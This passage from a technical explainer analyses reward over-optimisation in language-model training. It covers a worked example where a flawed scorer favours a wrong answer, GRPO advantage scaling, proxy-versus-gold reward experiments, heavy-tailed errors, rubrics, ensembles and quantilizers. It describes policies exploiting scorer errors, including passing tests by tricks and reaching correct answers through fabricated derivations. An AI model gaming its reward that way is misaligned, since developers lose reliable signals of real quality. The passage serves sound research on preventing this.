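The four invented answers have scores of 1.0 for A, 0.9 for B, 0.2 for C and 1.5 for D, but only A and B are truly good. When the reward is the score and β is 0.1, the formula gives D a weight of 0.02 · exp(15), or about 65,400, and A a weight of 0.40 · exp(10), or about 8,800. B's weight is about 2,400 and C's is about 2, so D gets 65,400 out of 76,600, or about 85 per cent of the probability. The table shows the best policy in each case, with probabilities in per cent.

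| Reward | β | A | B | C | D | Truly good (A + B) | KL from the reference model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference model | – | 40.0 | 30.0 | 28.0 | 2.0 | 70.0 | 0 |
| Score | 1 | 48.2 | 32.7 | 15.2 | 4.0 | 80.9 | 0.05 |
| Score | 0.3 | 54.0 | 29.0 | 2.6 | 14.3 | 83.1 | 0.37 |
| Score | 0.1 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 85.3 | 14.7 | 2.99 |
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 48.6 | 36.5 | 12.5 | 2.4 | 85.1 | 0.07 |
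| 0 or 1 | 0.3 | 54.8 | 41.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 95.9 | 0.27 |
| 0 or 1 | 0.1 | 55.6 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 97.2 | 0.33 |

With the score as reward, moderate optimisation helps because it mostly moves probability away from C. The share of good answers peaks at about 86 per cent, when β is a little above 0.4. As β falls further, probability shifts to D, which scores half a point more than A. That difference multiplies D's odds against A by only 1.6 when β is 1, but by 148 when β is 0.1. Before optimisation, those odds are 1 to 20, so D becomes the most probable answer once β is below about 0.17.

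With the 0-or-1 reward, D also passes and gains, but never by more than the other passing answers. Its share rises from 2 per cent to 2.8 per cent, the same as in the filtered model, and goes no higher however small β becomes.

The comparison is not quite fair, because equal β does not mean equal KL divergence. At β = 0.1, the score has moved the policy about nine times as far from the reference model as the 0-or-1 reward has. The two rewards also have different ceilings on this divergence. Dymetman shows that the divergence of the best policy can never exceed −ln of the probability that the reference model gives to the top-scoring outputs. For the 0-or-1 reward, these are all the passing answers, so the ceiling is −ln 0.72, or 0.33. For the score, D is the only top-scoring output, so the ceiling is −ln 0.02, or 3.9. Lowering β can therefore move the policy much further from the reference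 model under the score.

We can instead match the divergence by setting β to about 0.32 for the score, which moves the policy as far as the 0-or-1 reward does at β = 0.1. The share of good answers is then 84 per cent with the score and 97 per cent with the 0-or-1 reward. D's share is 13 per cent with the score and under 3 per cent with the 0-or-1 reward. Most of the collapse at β = 0.1 therefore comes from how far the policy moved, but the clear difference that remains is due to the shape of the reward.

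These numbers favour the threshold because D is rare under the reference model and the cutoff is low enough to let A and B through. If the developer raised the cutoff from 0.8 to 1.2, only D would pass, and at β = 0.1 the 0-or-1 reward would raise D's share of the outputs to 99.8 per cent, a worse result than the score gives. Ranking would have the advantage if the scorer had no flaw, so that D never came up. At β = 0.1 both rewards would almost eliminate C, but the score would favour A over B by 78 to 22, in line with the teacher who ranked A first, while the 0-or-1 reward would leave them at 57 to 43.

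### What GRPO does to the reward

The calculations so far assume that the policy receives the reward unchanged, but popular training algorithms rescale it first. **Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)**, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, draws a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

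Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The group mean replaces the *critic*, a second model that older algorithms train to predict the reward.

Subtracting the mean removes any constant that a Bradley–Terry model has added to all the scores for a prompt. The division also removes the scale, so multiplying every score by ten leaves the advantages unchanged. The β values in the table therefore don't carry over to GRPO.

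For a 0-or-1 reward, let p be the share of the group that passes. The mean is then p and the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), which gives

advantage of a pass = √((1−p)/p), and advantage of a fail = −√(p/(1−p))

If one output in a group of eight passes, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the seven that fail gets −0.38. If seven pass, each gets 0.38 and the one that fails gets −2.65. The rarer result always has the larger weight. Training on a hard prompt therefore mostly reinforces the few successes, and training on an easy one mostly suppresses the few failures.

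In the Moon example, with a group large enough to match the reference model's probabilities, A, B and D each get an advantage of 0.62 and C gets −1.60. With the score as reward, A gets 0.68, B 0.40, C −1.56 and D 2.08. The score therefore reinforces D most strongly when it is sampled, which happens in about one in seven groups of eight.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out where this leads when training repeats it. In each round, the analysis calculates the advantages from the current pass rate p and then finds the best policy under the KL penalty. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the new pass rate satisfies

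logit(new pass rate) = logit(p₀) + 1 / ( β · √(p(1−p)) )

This formula differs from the plain one only in the square root, which is never larger than one half. GRPO therefore behaves as if β were at most half its stated value, and much smaller than that when p is close to 0 or 1. In the Moon example with β at 1, the plain objective settles at a pass rate of 87 per cent. Under GRPO the pass rate rises from 72 to 96 per cent in the first round, to 99.8 per cent in the second, and then to practically 100. A heavier penalty can keep the pass rate lower, and with β at 5 it settles at about 81 per cent. In every case, outputs that pass keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model, because they all receive the same advantage.

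Mroueh proves that if the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, any pass rate at which this process settles is higher than the initial one. But the process doesn't always settle. With β at 5 and an initial pass rate of 0.1 per cent, the formula first gives 35 per cent, then about 0.15 per cent, and keeps oscillating.

The analysis leaves out clipping, which limits how far a single update can change an output's probability, and it assumes that each round finds the exact optimum. In the accompanying experiment, one pass of GRPO over GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised a half-billion-parameter model's success rate on test questions from 21 to 37.5 per cent. The success rate hardly changed on questions that the model never solved at the start, as the theory predicts. But at the β used, 0.1, the formula gives a success rate near 100 per cent for almost any question that the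 model can sometimes solve. The training run ended far from its optimum, so the formula is more reliable for the direction of training than for its result.

### Groups without a signal

If every output in a group passes, or every output fails, all the rewards equal the mean and all the advantages are zero. Generating such a group takes as much compute as any other, but its rewards provide no training signal. About 7 per cent of groups of eight are uniform when the pass rate is 72 per cent, rising to 92 per cent when the pass rate is 99 per cent. A threshold objective therefore loses its training signal as the pass rate approaches 100 per cent, which also limits how far it can change the policy.

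*PAPO* (2026) measured this on Qwen2.5-7B. During training, the share of outputs with zero advantage rose from about 40 to 69 per cent while accuracy plateaued. This fits the explanation, but both changes would also occur if the model had learned what it could from the dataset.

One way to avoid uniform groups is to choose prompts of middling difficulty. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, fixing their hypotheses in advance and giving every method the same budget of generated tokens. A small predictor estimated the model's chance of success on each of 24 candidate prompts, and training mostly used the prompts with estimates closest to one half. Compared with ordinary GRPO, accuracy on held-out problems rose by 1.7 percentage points for one small model and 0.8 for another. However, ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate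 came within half a point of these results. Uniform groups waste computation, but avoiding them seems to bring only a small gain, at least in models of this size.

A developer can also create a contrast artificially by adding k made-up outputs with a reward of 0 to a group in which every output passed. The real outputs then get a positive advantage again. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) derives the size of this advantage. With eight real outputs, each gets an advantage of 0.33 if one artificial failure is added and 0.97 if eight are. The advantage keeps growing with k, but the paper reports that larger advantages did not improve performance. This isn't very surprising, since the added zeros contain no information about which of the passing outputs is better.

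Discarding the uniform groups makes training overrate correct answers on very easy prompts, a side effect that *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses. If a model passes 99 per cent of the time on a prompt, a correct output should get an advantage of about 0.10. But every group of eight that training keeps contains at least one failure, so its correct outputs get at least 0.38.

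### Small gaps, large updates

Graded scores almost never tie, so a group nearly always produces an update. But dividing by the group's standard deviation makes that update large even when the scores hardly differ. In a group of two, rewards of 1.00 and 1.01 become advantages of −1 and +1, exactly as rewards of 0 and 1 do. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) states that in any group of two, only the sign of the reward difference affects the advantages. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) shows the same problem in a larger group, where the advantages are about −1.22, 0 and +1.22 whether the rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1 or 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55.

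A 0-or-1 reward limits this effect. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) notes that in groups of up to 16 with mixed results, the standard deviation is at least 0.24. It can't exceed 0.5, so dividing by it multiplies the differences between rewards by a factor between 2 and about 4. With continuous rewards, the standard deviation has no such minimum, so the factor can be much larger.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) tests rewards for recommending items when up to 40 people have each named something they would accept. If the reward is the share of people who named an item, a list with an item that one person named can earn the same advantage in its group as a list with an item that all 40 named. In one run with this averaged reward, the divergence from the reference model jumped from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally with the same reward once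 the researchers controlled the length of the lists, and they describe the 40-fold amplification as a worst case. For their main method, they still chose a 0-or-1 reward, which counts an item as correct if anyone named it.

Amplifying small gaps between scores does harm when the gaps are mostly noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a score as true quality plus noise. Dividing by the spread of scores does little damage when good and bad outputs differ clearly, but when the outputs are about equally good, most of the spread is noise, and the division scales that noise up to the size of a real difference in quality. The paper reports that leaving out the division improved results with dense, noisy scores and made little difference with 0-or-1 rewards in mathematics. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation, where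 reward models give nearly identical scores to similar images. It calls the result an "illusory advantage" and attributes reward hacking to it.

*AlphaBet* (2026) describes training models to forecast events with a *proper scoring rule*, a graded reward that is highest on average when a forecaster reports the probabilities it actually assigns. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation made the reported probabilities steadily worse, mainly by making them too extreme, while the share of correct top answers hardly changed. The division distorted the gaps between rewards, which carried the information about how confident to be.

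These results support leaving out the division when rewards are graded, as the variant Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") does. But this does not always help. In the control tasks of *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, which have continuous rewards, average scores with and without the division differed by at most 0.003 at every batch size, except in one setting.

With 0-or-1 rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation mainly affects how much each prompt counts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of a GRPO update is proportional to that standard deviation, √(p(1−p)), where p is the pass rate. Without the division, it is proportional to p(1−p). When the pass rate rises from 50 to 99 per cent, the update shrinks to a fifth of its size with the division and to a twenty-fifth without it. The division therefore lets very easy and very hard prompts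 influence training for longer.

### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Small gaps between rewards can also slow training if the algorithm does not enlarge them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish a reward model's accuracy from its *reward variance*. Accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly, while reward variance measures how widely its scores vary across the outputs the policy is likely to produce. They prove that low variance makes training slow, however accurate the reward model is. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as 1 divided by the cube root of the variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer.

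In the experiments, a model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained on several reward models, and a strong public reward model stood in for human judgement. One reward model ranked every pair correctly but gave scores that were close together. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on models that ranked only about 59 to 66 per cent of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly. In the first epochs, some of these less accurate models worked better than training on the true reward. That advantage didn't last, because their gains levelled off sooner and could turn into losses. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, compared with −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including one the researchers built to be accurate but slow, so they don't show that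 accuracy is useless.

If a fraction p of outputs pass, a 0-or-1 reward has a variance of p(1−p), which is largest when half pass and close to zero when nearly all or nearly none do. Razin and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to set the cutoff where the current policy sometimes passes and sometimes fails. It also fits the earlier experiment on inferring a preference, in which a very strict cutoff left the model with too few rewards to learn from. For a graded score, the variance depends on how well the reward model separates the outputs of the policy being trained, and the same reward model may do this well for one policy and poorly for another.

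The researchers also tested this with four public reward models and several policies. No reward model was best for all the policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increases in its own score. Because it was inaccurate, it did not produce the largest increases in the true reward.

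## How does ranking lead to over-optimisation?

A reward model's score for an answer combines the answer's true quality with an error. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning select for high scores, so they can favour an answer because it is good, because the reward model overrates it, or both. If a hundred answers are equally good, the errors alone determine which one ranks first.

When quality varies too, the outcome depends on which of the two varies more. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, where quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution:

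expected extra quality = extra score · Var(quality) / [ Var(quality) + Var(error) ]

If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, half of any score above the average for the model's outputs comes from quality and half from error. The best of 16 outputs then scores 2.5 points above average, with 1.25 points from each. The best of 256 scores 4 points above average, with 2 points from each. Stronger selection therefore selects outputs with larger errors, and the score overstates the improvement by more points. But quality still rises, so this kind of error cannot explain why training past a certain point makes outputs worse.

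Quality can fall if the reward model's errors follow a pattern that the policy can exploit. As training moves the policy away from the reference model, it produces outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping, because longer answers were always better in the training data. They call this *extremal Goodhart* and the milder effect of random noise *regressional Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Answer D about the Moon, which repeats a common mistake at great length, is an extremal case.

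### A reward model in place of people

To observe over-optimisation directly, researchers need to know the true quality of outputs throughout training, which would take an enormous number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers. The researchers took 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using both best-of-n and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, mostly without a KL penalty, and checked the results with the gold model.

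As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b·ln d)

The gold score starts at zero, a describes the early gains, and b describes how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce them. Each method has its own values of a and b. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The decline is slower under reinforcement learning, where the score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the divergence.

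The researchers chose these formulas for their fit and did not derive them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000, accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

They did not have to measure the divergence for best-of-n, because it follows from n. Let u be the share of possible outputs that score below a given output. If no two outputs tie, best-of-n multiplies that output's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives

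KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The table compares this formula with the chance that best-of-n selects D in the Moon example, which is the chance that D appears at least once among the n draws.

| n | KL from the formula | Chance of selecting D |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 8% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 28% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99% |

Ties make the true divergence smaller than the formula gives. The Moon example has only four possible outputs, so the same answer often appears several times in a batch, and the divergence at n = 256 is 3.9 instead of 4.55. If all outputs have the same score, best-of-n changes nothing.

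Larger proxies reached higher gold scores, and b fell smoothly as proxy size increased. More data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, so the more capable policy did not exploit the proxy more in this experiment.

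Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a similar improvement, so the same KL value does not mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier, because it did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

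The gold model makes over-optimisation measurable but simplifies the problem. It is a neural network of the same family as the proxies, so the proxies may learn to predict its scores more easily than people's judgements. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what judges choose and what they want. If people choose a confident wrong answer, a proxy that predicts their choices perfectly will still reward it.

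### How much reward a given divergence allows

The formula for the best policy shows how much the score can rise. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β · ln( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · ln Z

We can average both sides over the best policy's outputs, then over the reference model's outputs, and subtract the second average from the first. Z cancels, which leaves

gain in average reward = β · [ KL( π* ‖ π_ref ) + KL( π_ref ‖ π* ) ]

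The sum in brackets is called the *Jeffreys divergence*. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues prove this result in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026). The result replaces an earlier rule of thumb that the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence. They also show how to estimate the limit before training, from about a thousand scored outputs of the reference model per prompt.

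In the Moon example with β at 0.1, the two divergences are 2.99 and 3.68. Their sum times 0.1 is 0.67, which equals the rise in the average score, from 0.76 to 1.42. But the share of good answers falls from 70 to 15 per cent, because the limit applies to any reward the developer uses, including a flawed one.

Errors in that reward have an exponential effect. If the score is true quality plus an error, the policy that is best for the score is related to the one that is best for true quality by

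π_score(y) ∝ π_true(y) · exp( error(y)/β )

Suppose D deserves the same score as C, 0.2, so the reward model overrates it by 1.3. This error multiplies D's weight by 3.7 when β is 1 and by about 440,000 when β is 0.1. An error shared by every answer to a prompt still cancels, so the distortion depends on how much more the reward model overrates one answer than another.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared real methods with the limit on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and responding safely to harmful prompts. Best-of-n came close to the limit at every divergence they tested. PPO and GRPO fell well short, even in the best runs across many settings. This agrees with the earlier finding that reinforcement learning uses more divergence for the same improvement. However, the limit concerns only how efficiently a method raises the score, and a more efficient method also needs less divergence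 to reach outputs that exploit the scorer.

### When a KL penalty does not protect quality

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can completely fail to protect true quality if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows.

Suppose that errors exceed a large value x with probability 1/x³. An error above 1,000 then has a chance of one in a billion. A policy that produces such outputs 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, gains at least 10 points of average reward with a divergence of only 0.15. A policy that instead produces errors above 100,000 once in every 10,000 outputs gains the same 10 points with a divergence of about 0.002. If errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the first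 policy would have a divergence of about 5,000.

A policy can therefore obtain any amount of reward with almost no divergence by making the errors rarer and larger, while nearly all its outputs remain as they were. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart* because true quality ends up no better than before training. This is also why the formula for the best policy requires a reward with an upper limit, since the objective may otherwise have no maximum. Selecting outputs above a cutoff has a similar weakness. If the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed and independent of quality, the average quality of the selected outputs falls back to its original level as the cutoff rises.

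Optimisation works much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. If quality also has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality rises without limit as β falls. Both conditions on the errors are necessary. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors average zero at every level of quality and are large only for middling outputs. Almost all the outputs with extreme scores are then middling, so stronger selection cannot produce excellent ones.

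The researchers examined two public reward models to see which case applies in practice, and found no sign of heavy tails. When one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 outputs of a chat model, the scores looked roughly normally distributed. The researchers also used a search algorithm to find word sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, for a divergence of 13.35. However, they could search only a tiny part of the possible outputs, and both reward models are now old.

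If the errors are light-tailed, the decline in the gold score must have some other cause. Kwa and colleagues think that errors and quality are probably not independent, and that features that inflate an answer's score also make the answer worse. This fits the length example, since padding an answer inflates its score and annoys the reader. Their proof also shows only that catastrophic policies exist, so training may well find a different one.

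### Telling excellent answers from good ones

These problems could be a reason either to stop ranking good answers against each other or to rank them more accurately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) take the second view in *Chasing the Tail*, arguing that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the highest-scored outputs, and that a reward model can guide training well if it orders those outputs correctly.

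Their theory ranks outputs by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and treats the scorer as shuffling these ranks. If the reward is u, the rank the scorer assigns, the best policy gives each output a weight of exp(u/β), so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. The top tenth of outputs by score receives 15 per cent of the probability when β is 1 and 63 per cent when β is 0.1. Mistakes at the bottom of the scale therefore matter less as optimisation gets stronger.

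If the scorer reverses the order of the best half of outputs, strong optimisation produces outputs of only median quality. If it orders the top tenth correctly and reverses the rest, the policy's win rate against the reference model approaches that of a policy trained with a perfect scorer once its divergence from that model is moderate. If it orders about the top 40 per cent correctly, still reversing the rest, the win rate is close to the best possible at every divergence.

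The assumptions favour this conclusion somewhat. In the theory, the score depends only on true quality, which rules out a scorer that gives a higher score to the longer of two equally good answers. The theory also measures success by rank, so moving from the 95th to the 99th percentile counts as progress even if readers would hardly notice. The advantage of ordering the top outputs can also be small. Under the same assumptions, a perfect scorer that accepts the best tenth of outputs without ranking them gives a win rate of 95 per cent at a divergence of 2.3, compared with about 96.3 per cent for perfect ranking at the same divergence.

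The experiment is more persuasive. It uses *rubrics*, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. Another language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share it meets. Two strong answers can easily get the same total. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 two strong answers and asked it to identify the differences and add them to the rubric. For one medical prompt, the new criterion was mentioning the need for urgent imaging, which only one of two previously tied answers did.

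They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on rubrics made in several ways. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The "diverse" version used a wider set of strong models. The table shows win rates on health questions against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. HealthBench is a separate medical test with expert-written criteria. The last two columns give the share of answer pairs that each kind of rubric ordered correctly, counting ties as mistakes.

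| How the rubric was made | Win rate | HealthBench | Pairs of strong answers | Pairs of weak answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| From the prompt only | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One pair of great answers | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four diverse pairs of great answers | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

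The clearest comparison is between one good pair and one great pair, because they add similar amounts of information. The great pair gave better results in training although it was slightly worse at ordering weak answers, as the theory predicts. The last two rows fit the theory less well, since the diverse pairs led to a better policy despite somewhat lower accuracy on strong answers. Results on general and financial prompts improved in the same order as the win rates on health questions.

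Better rubrics also delayed over-optimisation. With the simplest rubrics, or those refined with a single pair, performance peaked early and then dropped quickly. With rubrics refined using four diverse pairs, performance stayed high for much longer but still declined late in training. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, which helps isolate the effect of the refinements but may overstate it. The HealthBench results provide a useful check, and they still show an improvement, though a smaller one.

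### What better scorers repair

One way to reduce errors without writing better criteria is to ask several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data, with different random starting points, and tested three ways to combine their scores. The first takes the average. The second takes the lowest score, so a single sceptical model can stop an overrated answer. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

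reward = mean score − λ · variance of the scores

If four models give D a score of 1.5, the fifth gives it 0.2, and all five give A 1.0, then D's average is 1.24 and it ranks above A. Using each output's lowest score instead of its average puts D far below A, at 0.2 against 1.0.

The researchers used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and, in some runs, reversed a quarter of its labels to imitate disagreement between people. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, they saw no over-optimisation with the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, but averaging led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. In PPO, the two cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a β of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

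This works only when the models make different mistakes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging more reward models brings the trained policy's true reward closer to the best possible, but they assume the errors average to zero. If judges consistently favour long answers, all five models can learn the same preference, and neither the average nor the lowest score will correct it.

Developers can also collect new judgements on the policy's current outputs, retrain the reward model, and repeat the process. This directly addresses the problem of unfamiliar outputs. From their fitted curves, Gao and colleagues predicted that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds would raise the final gold score by b·d·ln k. The second round would add 0.69 times b·d, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round, and under it, extra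 rounds do not reduce the losses from random noise.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF, again with a larger reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, which roughly fits the predicted pattern. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round with every method they used.

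Using the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable choice, because a policy that had already over-optimised often failed to recover with further training, even with a better reward model. Averaging the reward models from different rounds helped little when they were small and more when they were larger. The policy had only 410 million parameters and the reward models at most 160 million, so the exact number of useful rounds may not carry over to current systems.

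The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader explanation for the errors that remain. It proposes that any reward compresses many qualities, such as truthfulness, clarity and safety, into a simple signal, so very different outputs can receive the same score. Optimisation then favours whichever is easiest to produce. Repeated rounds may not solve this, because the policy and the scorer can adapt to each other and develop shared blind spots. This is still a hypothesis, but the survey gathers some relevant evidence. DPO also over-optimises, although it has no separate reward model. Reward models that reason before giving a score do better on validation tests than those that answer directly, but the advantage often shrinks or reverses when developers use them to train a policy.

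Compression affects pass-or-fail rewards as well as rankings. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to a valid derivation and a fabricated one that happens to reach the correct answer.

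## Does a cutoff or a cap prevent over-optimisation?

A cutoff can put an exact limit on the harm a flawed scorer causes, but only if the starting model is safe and training keeps the policy close to the filtered model. The argument starts from the *quantilizer*, a rule for choosing outputs that Jessica Taylor proposed and named in 2016. A developer ranks a trusted model's outputs by score, keeps the top fraction q, and draws one of those at random with their relative probabilities unchanged.

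### A limit on harm

Let c(y) be the harm that output y does, which is zero or more. The quantilizer drops the outputs outside the best fraction and scales up the rest by 1/q, so no output becomes more than 1/q times as probable as before:

π_q(y) ≤ π_ref(y) / q

Multiplying both sides by c(y) and adding up over all outputs gives

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected harm under the trusted model

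The scorer appears nowhere in the proof. The limit therefore holds even if the scorer gives its highest scores to the most harmful outputs.

The filtered model is a quantilizer whose fraction q is the pass rate. In the Moon example, the reference model's pass rate is 0.72, so D can make up at most 0.02/0.72, or 2.8 per cent, of the filtered model's outputs. D reaches that limit because it passes the cutoff. With the stricter cutoff of 1.2, q is 0.02 and the limit rises to 100 per cent, which D also reaches. The same limit applies to the best policy under a 0-or-1 reward at every β, because that policy never multiplies an output's probability by more than 1 divided by the pass rate. With the score as the reward and β at 0.1, D became 43 times as probable.

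Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because it multiplies an output's probability by at most n. But for the same worst case, the quantilizer selects higher-scoring outputs. The best of ten outputs ranks at the 91st percentile on average, while a random draw from the top tenth averages the 95th, and neither method makes any output more than ten times as probable. No rule with this tenfold limit can achieve a higher average score than drawing from the top tenth, which already gives the highest-scoring outputs all the probability the limit allows.

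The guarantee depends on the quality of the trusted model. If that model gives a dangerous answer once in a million outputs and q is 1 per cent, the quantilizer may give one in 10,000. A service that answers ten million prompts a day could then give a thousand dangerous answers a day. Filtering can also fail on hard tasks. If a model solves a programming problem correctly 0.1 per cent of the time and passes the tests by a trick 0.5 per cent of the time, five in six of the outputs that pass will be tricks. The proof also assumes that the harm of each output is fixed, so it doesn't cover answers that are harmless once but harmful when a model gives them to everybody.

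The trained policy must also resemble the filtered model. A developer can ensure this by sampling from the reference model until an output passes, but reinforcement learning does not guarantee it. Without a KL penalty, a policy that always gives answer D still earns the full reward at a cutoff of 0.8.

### Rewards that level off

A developer who wants to keep some ranking can use a saturating reward. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) derives one from probability. Suppose that each output is either good or not, and that the aim is to sample from the reference model's good outputs. By Bayes' rule, the target is

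π(y | good) = π_ref(y) · p(good | y) / p(good)

The best policy under a KL penalty with β at 1 is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)). The two match if

r(y) = ln p(good | y)

For a classifier trained on pass-or-fail labels, p(good | y) is σ(s), where s is the classifier's score, so the reward is ln σ(s). Bradley–Terry scores need another step because they have no fixed zero, and a curved transformation gives different results if a constant shifts the scores. The paper's solution is to choose a *reference answer* to the same prompt and subtract its score, so that any constant cancels:

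r_new(y) = ln σ( r(y) − r(reference answer) )

"Good" now means that a judge would prefer y to the reference answer.

The filtered model is the special case in which p(good | y) is always 0 or 1. For any β, the best policy weights each output by p(good | y) raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, this weight is the probability that ten independent judges would all accept the output.

The logarithm is also why adding transformed rewards works like a logical "and". If helpfulness and safety are judged independently, the probability that an answer is both helpful and safe is the product of the two probabilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the two transformed rewards add up to the logarithm of that combined probability. Suppose one answer has a 90 per cent chance of being helpful and a 90 per cent chance of being safe, while another has a 99.99 per cent chance of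 being helpful but only a 20 per cent chance of being safe. The untransformed scores add up to 4.4 for the first answer and 7.8 for the second, because the second answer's very high helpfulness score outweighs its low safety score. The transformed rewards add up to −0.21 and −1.61, which puts the safer answer first.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses the sigmoid itself, without the logarithm, and averages it over M reference answers:

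r_new(y) = (1/M) · Σ σ( r(y) − r(reference answer m) )

This is called Preference As Reward (PAR) because each term is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a judge would prefer the new answer to one of the reference answers. If the reference answers score 0, 1 and 3, an answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 0.63. Raising its score to 8 adds only 0.37, and the reward can never exceed 1.

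*Clipping*, a simpler method, replaces every score above a maximum with that maximum, and often raises scores below a minimum to that minimum. The table compares the three methods for a single reference answer, with the maximum set 2 points above that answer's score.

| Score minus reference answer's score | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid (PAR) | Clipped at 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −4 | −4.02 | 0.02 | −4 |
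| −2 | −2.13 | 0.12 | −2 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.88 | 2 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.98 | 2 |
| 8 | −0.0003 | 0.9997 | 2 |

All three methods flatten the reward for high scores, but they treat poor answers differently. The log-sigmoid is almost a straight line below the reference answer's score, so it separates a terrible answer from a poor one nearly as strongly as the original score does. The sigmoid is steepest at the reference answer's score and flattens in both directions, so it does little to move a policy from terrible answers to poor ones.

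### What a ceiling can and cannot do

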